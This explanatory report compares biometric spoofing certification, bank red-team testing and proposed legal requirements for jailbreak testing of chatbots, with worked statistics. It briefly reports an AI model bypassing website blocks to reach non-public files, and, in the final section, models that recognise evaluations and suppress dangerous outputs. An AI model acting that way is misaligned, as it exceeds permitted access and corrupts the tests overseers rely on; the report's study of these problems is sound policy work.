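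The international standard for testing this is ISO/IEC 30107-3, whose current edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). It sorts fakes into types by how the attacker makes them. Gelatine fingers made from one recipe are a single type, whoever's fingerprint they copy, and a second recipe counts as another type. Testers must report an error rate for each type:

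error rate for type t = fakes of type t accepted as genuine / attempts with type t

ISO/IEC also recommends reporting the highest of these rates among the types of fake available to an attacker with given resources, such as time, expertise and equipment. The reasoning is that an attacker who can make several types will use the one that works best. Attackers may also have fakes that nobody tested, which makes the highest observed rate a safer guide than the average. However, the highest rate overstates the danger from attackers who know less than the laboratory and pick a fake at random.

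Testers must also report errors on genuine users, for the same reason that chatbot tests need harmless requests. In one of the standard's illustrations, a strict setting rejects all fakes but also 65% of genuine users, while a looser one rejects only 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of fakes.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so a product described as "tested to" the standard may have performed badly. A buyer still needs to know the result and the pass limit the laboratory used. The American laboratory iBeta sets its own limits. According to its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, Level 1 testers have eight hours per attack type and equipment found in an ordinary home or office, and no attack may succeed. For Level 2, iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022) allowed $300 of materials per attack type and a 1% attack success rate.

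A CMC ATI product passed Level 1 in May 2026. iBeta's *CMC ATI PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes up to 150 attacks of each type, none of which made the software accept a fake face as real. Even with no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate for an attack type could be as high as 2%.

### The limits that FIDO and Android set

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components for devices. It also certifies services that compare a selfie with an identity document. Android sorts phone sensors into three classes. The table combines the limits in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) with those in Android's *Measure biometric unlock security*. Level B attacks are more demanding than Level A attacks.

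| Scheme | Any single attack type | All types together | Level A / Level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% | – | – |
| FIDO component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% | – | – |
| FIDO remote face check | 7% | 4% | – |
| Android Class 3, formerly "Strong" | 40%, with 7% strongly recommended | 7% | 7% / 20% |
| Android Class 2, formerly "Weak" | 40%, with 20% strongly recommended | 20% | 20% / 30% |
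| Android Class 1, formerly "Convenience" | 40%, with 30% strongly recommended | 30% | 30% / 40% |

The official list of changes for Android 16, Android (2025), includes none to the section on biometric sensors.

A FIDO laboratory tests a biometric product with six Level A and eight Level B attack types. For each type, it makes one fake for each of 15 people and tries each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per type and 2,100 in total. To meet the 7% limit, the product may accept at most ten of the 150 attempts for any type. Before testing, the laboratory checks that its fakes are good enough, for example by trying them on a system without spoof detection, because badly made fakes would make the product look robust. Four of the Level B types must suit the technology under test, so the attacks are partly adapted to the defence.

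Android's biometric tests also use adaptive attacks. Before the scored test of a face scanner, testers move each fake around the phone in steps of ten degrees to find the position that unlocks it most reliably. They then attack from that position.

The FIDO Alliance and Android calculate an attack's success rate differently, even when the number of attempts is fixed and the outcome is clear. If a sensor can't get a usable reading from a fake, FIDO counts the attempt as a failed attack, while Android excludes it. If a fake unlocks a phone in 10 of 150 attempts and the sensor gets no usable reading in 50 of the others, the success rate is 6.7% under FIDO's rule and 10% under Android's.

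A 7% limit on the success rate per attempt allows a higher success rate over several attempts. FIDO requires remote face checks to stop after five tries but recommends switching off limits on the number of tries during the test. If each try had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker with five tries would get through about 30% of the time.

Android's 7% limit reflects what sensors could already achieve. In 2018, Android Developers Blog explained that most fingerprint systems had a spoof acceptance rate of about 7%, which made that figure a suitable starting point for other biometrics. Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* wanted a limit closer to 1% for a sensor described as strong. FIDO's January 2018 draft allowed 20% for most attack types and 50% for the rest. The 2020 version reduced the limit to 7%, and a 2021 revision added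 the easier 15% level.

### An average of 3.9% and a fake that works 30% of the time

Suppose that a laboratory tests a face scanner with ten types of fake, using each equally often. Nine types succeed 1% of the time and the tenth, a particular kind of mask, succeeds 30% of the time. The average success rate is

(9 × 1% + 30%) / 10 = 3.9%

The scanner's overall rate of 3.9% meets FIDO's 4% limit for remote face checks, but its 30% rate for the mask exceeds the 7% limit for a single attack type. It would also fail both levels of the component programme. It might still qualify for Android's Class 3, where the limits are 7% overall and 40% for a single type, but that also depends on the mask's level and how many other attack types are in that level.

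The worst-type rule is better here, since anyone who learns about the mask will use it. An average is also easy to improve without changing the product. If the laboratory added 20 more types that each succeed 1% of the time, the average would fall to about 2%, but the worst rate would remain 30%. China's 90% pass mark for chatbots and the AILuminate benchmark's overall rate of unsafe answers are averages with the same weakness.

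Under the worst-type rule, adding a type can raise the worst rate but never lower it, so a company that chooses its own list has a reason to keep it short. FIDO avoids this by fixing the number of types and having its secretariat approve the laboratory's selection.

A product can also fail by chance, even when its true rates are below the limit. If every one of 14 types had a true success rate of 5%, each would have about a 13% chance of producing more than ten successes in 150 independent attempts. The product would stay within the 7% limit on all 14 only about 14% of the time. At a true rate of 2%, it would almost always pass. FIDO therefore expects companies to aim well below the limit.

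A stricter approach is to fail a product if one attack works repeatably. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, ISO/IEC says a scanner may pass the statistical test but then fail because an evaluator builds a "golden fake" that beats it repeatedly within the effort the evaluation allows. This is closer to how UK AISI tests chatbots, where one universal jailbreak is enough to break a safeguard.

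### When a new kind of fake appears

A good result doesn't show how well a scanner detects types of fake that the laboratory didn't test, as ISO/IEC acknowledges. If no type of fake in the test fooled a scanner more than 5% of the time, but someone later invents a mask that fools it 60% of the time, the scanner becomes easy to fool. Its old test report is still accurate about the fakes that were tested.

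A manufacturer can pass without being tested against the newest fake until the organisation that runs the scheme notices it, works out how to reproduce it and adds it to the test. FIDO added deepfake videos to both attack levels in August 2023. Android says it will revise its fingerprint protocol as new materials and techniques become practical, and asks manufacturers to devise a reasonable test themselves when no published one fits.

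An attacker can feed a deepfake directly into the software as if the camera had recorded it, instead of holding it up to the camera. For remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance requires the company to document its protection against such injection attacks and the laboratory to check the documentation. The laboratory doesn't have to attempt these attacks, so the certified success rates don't cover them.

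### How a bank test works

An intruder can enter a bank through a deceived employee, a stolen password, a software flaw or a supplier. A list of 14 attack types could not represent all of these, and EU law regulates the testing procedure instead. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing. In these tests, a red team imitates the methods of attackers who pose a real threat to that firm.

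The method comes from TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018 and revised in 2025 to match DORA. Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 turns most of it into binding detail. A test goes through six stages:

1. Scoping. After the authority notifies the bank, the bank has six months to submit a scope. It identifies critical functions, such as payments, and the systems behind them, including any that suppliers run. The authority has to validate the scope. A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the bank's systems.

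2. Threat intelligence. An outside firm studies who might attack this bank and how. The control team then chooses at least three attack scenarios. No more than one may be based on a speculative future threat.

3. The attack. The red team attacks live production systems for at least 12 weeks and reports progress at least weekly. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it some help, such as access to an internal system, so that one strong outer barrier doesn't leave everything behind it untested. The control team can also suspend the test if it threatens to cause damage.

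4. Joint replay. The defenders learn about the test when the attack is over. The red team delivers its report within four weeks and the defenders write their own account. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides go through it together, comparing what the attackers did with what the defenders noticed, and discuss what else could have happened.

5. Remediation plan. Once the authority is satisfied with both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a plan. It describes each shortcoming and its root cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the expected completion date.

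6. Attestation. The authority confirms that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. Authorities in other member states can then recognise the test, which spares the bank from repeating it for each of them.

Selected firms must undergo a red-team test at least every three years, though an authority can ask for more or less frequent tests depending on the firm's risks. The active attack alone lasts 60 working days, three times the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests for evaluating an AI model.

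The rules also require the manager of an external red team to have at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other members to have two years each. The testing firm must provide references from at least five earlier assignments and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire external testers for every third test. Threat intelligence must always come from an outside provider.

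Test managers from the authority follow the exercise from scoping to closure. They can object if the scope omits an important system or the plan makes the attack too easy, and such objections are harder to make after a company has submitted a finished report.

The bank receives no score and doesn't fail if the red team breaks in. The attestation confirms only that the test was sound, so a bank that the red team broke into completely can receive the same attestation as one that stopped every attack. The bank must then repair any weaknesses the test found. DORA requires it to have its own methods for checking that it has fully dealt with them, but no outside team has to repeat the attack.

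### A pass mark or a supervised process

A biometric spoofing test requires a product to reach a certain result, however its maker achieves it, while a red-team test requires a bank to take certain steps, whatever the result.

Outcome requirements let outsiders compare products. A company buying fingerprint readers can ask for FIDO's BioLevel 2 and know that no tested type of fake succeeded more than 7% of the time. The regulator doesn't need to watch every test if it trusts the laboratories. But the manufacturer has little reason to do better than the limit or to look for attacks that aren't on the list. FIDO laboratories give the manufacturer their recipes for the fakes well in advance, which makes the test fairer but also lets the manufacturer train a detector on those materials.

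Bank testers can follow whatever weakness they find, and they also test whether the defenders notice an intruder and respond. An equivalent AI test would include the developer's monitoring and account bans as well as the model's refusals. Bank test results can't be ranked, since each bank faces different scenarios and a different red team, and the detailed findings stay confidential, so customers can't use them to choose a bank. The authority needs enough skilled staff to judge whether a test was demanding, which could be difficult for the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

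Process requirements also depend on the company wanting to fix the problems it finds. A bank loses its own money and customers when thieves break in, so its interests largely match the supervisor's, but an AI developer may bear little of the harm when someone uses its model to attack a third party. A regulator that applied a similar process to AI without setting a limit on acceptable results would need the power to reject an inadequate remediation plan or restrict the product until the developer improved it.

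Neither approach transfers easily to general-purpose models. A face scanner makes one decision, whether the right living person is present, and the phone either unlocks or doesn't. A chatbot can give many kinds of harmful help, and a judge has to decide whether each answer counts as harmful. Testers must physically make each new fake finger, whereas a program can produce thousands of new jailbreaks in an hour. A fixed list of attack types would therefore go out of date much faster for chatbots than for scanners.

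The worst-type rule also becomes too severe if the attacker has no limits. If it counted any attack that UK AISI's experts could devise, every system in which they have found a universal jailbreak would fail. ISO/IEC's version avoids this by taking the worst rate only among attacks within a stated level of effort. For a chatbot, that could mean the best attack that a specialist finds in 40 hours. The rule suits narrow AI products better, because a product such as an agent that only pays invoices has a limited set of harmful actions.

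Repair is the greater difficulty in adapting bank tests to AI. A bank can usually close a hole by installing an update, withdrawing a password or separating two networks. A developer can train a model to resist a reported jailbreak, but close variants may still work, and the developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A remediation plan for AI would often have to limit the damage instead, for instance by removing an agent's access to payments or requiring a person to approve them.

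Android already uses the test result to limit what a manufacturer may use a sensor for, so a weakness that nobody can repair doesn't have to keep the whole phone off the market. A Class 1 sensor may unlock the phone, but the owner has to enter a PIN, pattern or password after four hours without use. Android also doesn't let apps rely on a Class 1 sensor, so a banking app can't accept a fingerprint from a sensor that fake fingerprints may fool 30% of the time.

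## What a legal testing requirement would have to contain

China's rules fix three of the seven parts of a complete test, the EU's fix one, and the published American order fixes none. In the table, "fixed" means the test or rule specifies the part, "open" means it leaves the part to whoever runs the test, and "none" means it doesn't address the part. The EU row covers the rules for systemic-risk models; Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, is even vaguer. The US row covers only the June 2026 order, and the secret framework that followed may specify more.

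| Case | Threat model | Version | Goals | Budget | Judge | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (RobustBench) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| Chatbots (AILuminate 1.0) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| Retest of 12 defences | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| UK AISI's time to break | Open | Fixed | Open | Open | Fixed | Fixed | None |
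| Agents (AgentDojo) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Open | Fixed | Fixed | None |
| EU | Open | Fixed | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| United States | None | Open | None | None | None | None | None |
| China | None | Fixed | Open | None | Open | Fixed | Fixed |
| Biometric components (FIDO) | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Banks (DORA) | Open | Fixed | Open | Fixed | Open | None | None |

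Researchers have settled most of the technical parts of a testing requirement but have no authority to set a pass mark. The three legal systems have that authority, yet none specifies an attack budget or makes companies measure how often the judges scoring their tests are wrong. China sets pass marks for a test that involves no attacker, while the EU requires adversarial testing but lets each developer choose the pass mark. A regulator could therefore take much of a requirement from existing tests, and would mostly need to add decisions about who bears the cost and how much risk is acceptable.

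### An audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) looked for gaps in three voluntary frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the documents line by line and noted every recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They found 136 such concerns and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Four industry experts then checked a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three experts accepted.

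Many of the concerns are about vague wording. NIST's framework mentions "acceptable limits" without defining them, and the ICO toolkit calls for "appropriate" measures against bias. Article 15 of the AI Act has the same weakness.

The researchers also rated each concern's probability and severity and built four indices from the ratings. The best known is the "compliance-security gap", which they present as the share of high-risk concerns that a framework leaves unaddressed. But their formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, so it doesn't account for whether anyone has addressed them. The published percentages also don't match the published counts.

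| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share, from these counts | Published "gap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

On the counts, the three frameworks are practically level. (One of the study's own tables swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI, and its discussion gives NIST's gap as 56.41%.)

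Two other indices don't measure what their names suggest. The root cause score is each cause's share of the total risk. These shares add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. The average is 0.25 for NIST and the ICO toolkit, which have four causes, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. The study treats ALTAI's higher figure as a finding. The "attack vector" index is 0.29 for NIST, 0.51 for ALTAI and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit. Squaring each cause's share of the concerns and adding the squares gives the same numbers, so the index measures how unevenly the concerns are spread across the causes and would be just as high if every concern were trivial.

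The list of vague passages is still useful to someone drafting a rule, but the indices aren't, and a legislator shouldn't quote them. The researchers acknowledge that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were never meant as security standards, and they didn't test whether organisations that follow the frameworks have weaker systems.

### Which systems, and what kind of rule

The simplest way to choose which systems to cover is by size or general capability. Australia's government took this approach on 10 November 2026, when it announced plans for six duties on developers of the most advanced models. In June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines had bypassed website blocks and reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the duties would include permitting independent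 evaluations, reporting incidents quickly and keeping up with changing standards. The government hasn't introduced a bill or set a date for one.

A size threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it misses small systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring. CSET notes that discussions of red-teaming often leave out the specialised models that scientists use. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every high-risk system go through threat modelling and adaptive red-teaming before release, with some attackers who know how the system works and some who don't. That would protect job applicants as well as chatbot users, but it would require far more skilled testers than exist.

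A regulator could instead apply the rule to any system that, without its safeguards, could give serious help with a harm such as building a chemical weapon. A short capability test would then exempt most products. This fits the advice of France's AI evaluation institute to begin with light tests and go deeper only where they show a signal, as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

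A rule can also demand a result, as it does for phone makers, or a supervised procedure, as it does for banks. There is a good case for combining the two. NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, distinguishes two kinds of comparability in its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but they may need to adapt the prompts to each model to find out what it can do. For attacks, this would mean fixing the goals, judge and metric while leaving attackers free to try any method. Results would then depend partly on the attackers' skill, so the rule would also need to set a minimum skill level.

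### Who tests and who pays

Developers know their systems best and can test them most cheaply, but they also gain from a good result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts outside testing as a complement to internal work "in appropriate contexts" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). American legislators are moving towards more outside testing. Senator Maria Cantwell looks to a federal testing role in her October framework, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing bills that would require independent tests of advanced systems.

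A testing requirement can only work if qualified testers are available. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the country's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies in 2024 and was worth about £1.01 billion. The department estimates that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. But the roadmap also says that independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market, and assurance covers much more than attacks. Few of these companies could do what UK AISI's red team does, so a law that required expert attacks on hundreds of products next year would probably get weak ones.

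Australia's planned requirements include a duty to permit third-party model evaluations, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, but this duty doesn't settle who commissions them. If a developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. A regulator could avoid this by charging developers a fee and assigning testers itself. It would then need staff who can tell a good red team from a bad one, and a flat fee would burden small companies most. At the very least, the report should disclose any financial relationship between the tester and the developer.

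### Access and protection for outside testers

An outside tester who tries to jailbreak a chatbot is usually breaking its terms of use. The company can close the tester's account or threaten legal action. In October 2024, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and researchers from Stanford, MIT and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluation. Many speakers wanted legal safe harbours, which would shield good-faith testers from lawsuits, and technical safe harbours, which would keep their accounts open.

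Criminals could claim the protection by posing as researchers, so a law could limit it to people who promptly report what they find and don't use or sell it. The law could also require them to register in advance, which would make genuine testers easier to recognise but would exclude many of the hobbyists who take part in public competitions.

A safe harbour works best alongside a procedure for disclosing flaws. In software security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. CSET considers such disclosure essential to secure software and suggests that AI testing could learn from it. But attacks on one AI model often work on other companies' models too, so a report to one developer may leave several others exposed. This is an argument for sending reports to a central body. A developer may also never fully close a jailbreak, so automatic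 publication after, say, 90 days could reveal an attack that still works.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need enough access to both the system and relevant background information. Deeper access makes a test more informative but gives an insider or thief more opportunity to copy the model. The paper proposes cryptographic and hardware methods to protect both sides' secrets, including the question sets that testers don't want developers to see. A legal duty to provide access would be easier to enforce if it listed what developers must supply beyond an ordinary account, such as versions of the model without safeguards, filter settings and a minimum number of queries per day.

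### What to publish and what to withhold

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI safety institute, recommends openness by default and distinguishes three audiences. The public would get the purpose, method, system settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. Governments and other trusted bodies could see sensitive details under controls. Developers would learn of vulnerabilities so they can fix them. Public reports would omit jailbreak methods and dangerous question sets but could describe how evaluators built and checked the questions.

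The institute wants almost every evaluation to report a confidence interval, since a model that succeeds on 87 of 100 tasks may be no better than one that succeeds on 83. It also wants evaluators to state how thoroughly people checked any automated scoring. Both requirements would be easy to write into law and would expose some of the worst faults in published attack rates.

Publishing only half the questions wouldn't prevent training to the test because, as ISED points out, developers can use published questions to generate similar ones. Evaluators may therefore have to withhold most of the set. An independent auditor who can read the whole set would then be the main protection against bad questions.

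### When to retest and what follows a failure

CSET recommends repeating red-teaming exercises regularly because systems change. A fixed testing schedule, like the one for banks, is easy to enforce, but on its own it is far too slow for a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks. Requiring a full test after every change would keep the results accurate but would be prohibitively expensive.

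A cheaper rule would require a short check after each change and a full retest after a new model, a serious incident or a newly published attack. The short check could use just 59 randomly chosen goals. If a change raises the share of goals that attackers achieve to 5%, this check has a 95% chance of finding at least one success (1 − 0.95^59). It would usually miss an increase from 0.1% to 1%, so it can't replace the full test. Jiang and colleagues also recommend logging prompt injections and tracking attack success rates after release, which would give the regulator a reason to order a retest early.

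Governments are considering several consequences for failure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a US draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Australia proposes significant penalties, though EconoTimes reports that it hasn't specified the amounts. A separate Australian review recommended examining a criminal offence of "failure to prevent".

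Blocking a release is the most effective enforcement measure before launch, provided that the developer can't spend months disputing what "reasonable" means. Liability for damage would make companies want to find weaknesses themselves. But as CSET observes, the harm from an AI output is hard to quantify, and liability wouldn't necessarily make companies more open about their tests. Heavy fines for a bad result could discourage companies from looking for weaknesses. It would be more sensible to punish concealment and missed repair deadlines severely, and to restrict a product that fails a test until the developer fixes it.

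### What the Paris Call leaves unspecified

The newest international commitment on testing, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, settles few of these questions. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies, and noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed.

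Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the declaration doesn't say who decides when that condition is met. It specifies no threat model, attack budget, judge, pass mark, deadline or penalty. The signatories also promise to comply with rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. That promise has no effect yet in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised any.

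To make results comparable, the declaration relies partly on NAAIMES, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU. Its guide would be the natural starting point for a shared protocol, but NAAIMES explicitly excludes red-teaming, safeguard testing and tests of agents from it, so there is no common method yet for the tests most important to the declaration. AISI says the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

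The most practical promise is to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository that could include red-teaming protocols. Even without a pass mark, this would let outsiders see how companies' testing differs.

### A sample requirement for one chatbot and one harm

Suppose a regulator wants to limit the practical help that a public chatbot gives with making chemical weapons. The developer hosts the chatbot and doesn't release its weights. The regulator wants 95% confidence that attackers will achieve fewer than 1% of their goals.

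If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in n independent goals would be 0.99^n. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 goals without a success are enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. But a system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would fail this test about 26% of the time. Allowing one success would require 473 goals for the same confidence, but that system would then pass about 92% of the time. A regulator that can run the extra goals should probably prefer the larger test.

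The calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, a true success rate of 1% will appear as 0.8%, and the test will need 373 goals instead of 299. To check the judge, testers could collect 100 harmful answers from an unguarded version of the model and require the judge to detect at least 90. Passing would show with 95% confidence that the judge detects more than 80% of answers like these. The unguarded version's answers also show whether the model has any dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to withhold.

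People have to read every answer the judge flags, to catch false alarms. The sample allows 200 attempts per goal, roughly the point at which the automated search in the retest of 12 defences stopped gaining much. With 373 goals, the judge may have to check 74,600 answers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of them, about 750 answers, it would report a successful attack for about 87% of goals, even if the system were perfectly safe.

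| Part | Sample rule |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider with ordinary accounts who knows how the safeguards work and can keep opening new sessions |
| System version | The product as sold, with its filters on and its version and settings recorded |
| Goals | 373 requests, drawn at random by the regulator from a secret list |
| Attack budget | 200 adaptive attempts per goal, then five experts working separately for 40 hours each |
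| Judge | A program that recognises at least 90 of 100 known harmful answers, with people checking everything it flags |
| Metric | Share of goals achieved at least once within the budget |
| Pass mark | No goal achieved, no universal jailbreak found, and at most 8 of 300 harmless chemistry questions refused |

With the refusal limit, the developer can't pass by blocking all chemistry questions. Eight refusals in 300 questions are few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true refusal rate is below 5%.

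The experts are there to find what the program misses, but their results are a weak measurement. If all five fail, as many as 45% of similar experts could still succeed within 40 hours. Showing that fewer than 10% would succeed requires 29 experts to try and all fail, which takes 1,160 hours of scarce labour.

The 40-hour minimum is also the most contestable number in the table. A system like the one UK AISI broke in just over seven hours would fail. A regulator might accept a shorter time if the developer shows that account bans and rapid repairs would stop a novice for much longer. It could also let a chatbot that fails the test stay on the market but restrict advanced chemistry to verified users, much as Android limits what a weak fingerprint reader may unlock.

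### Passing the sample and still being unsafe

A firm that can repeat the test in private could pass by luck, as with China's test. A system exactly at the 1% limit would have about a 51% chance of passing the 299-goal version at least once in 14 tries. The rule should therefore require firms to register each test before it starts and report every result.

The goals may also be less independent than they look. If the 299 requests are 60 different ones, each worded in about five ways, they may count as only 60 goals. If no attack succeeded, the success rate could then still be as high as about 4.9%, not 1%. This could be a serious problem for a narrow harm such as making a chemical weapon, because there may not be 300 different things to ask about it. Testing the whole list also wouldn't catch an attacker who divides a project into innocent-looking questions, none of which counts as a goal,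 so testers would need to score some complete projects as well as single answers.

An attacker may have a much larger budget than the test allows. Suppose each attempt on any goal has an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of success. An attacker making 200 attempts per goal would achieve about 0.1% of goals, so the system would usually pass the 299-goal test. A program making 200,000 attempts per goal would achieve about 63% of them. The developer's account limits have to prevent that many attempts, and testers should try to get around those limits as part of the test.

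The result also doesn't cover other harms, the next version of the chatbot or a leaked copy of the weights. A firm that spent its whole safety budget on this test could end up with uneven protection. UK AISI found this in one model, whose biological safeguards were far harder to break than its other safeguards. The regulator would have to keep replacing its secret questions, since the developer can log them during the test.

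The hardest failure to rule out is that a model behaves better because it recognises the test. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) cites research from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which models detected evaluations and suppressed dangerous outputs. A regulator could mix test requests into ordinary traffic through accounts that the developer can't identify, and compare the results with those of the official test. If the model refused far more often in the official test, the regulator would have grounds to reject the pass, even if the test results were recorded accurately.
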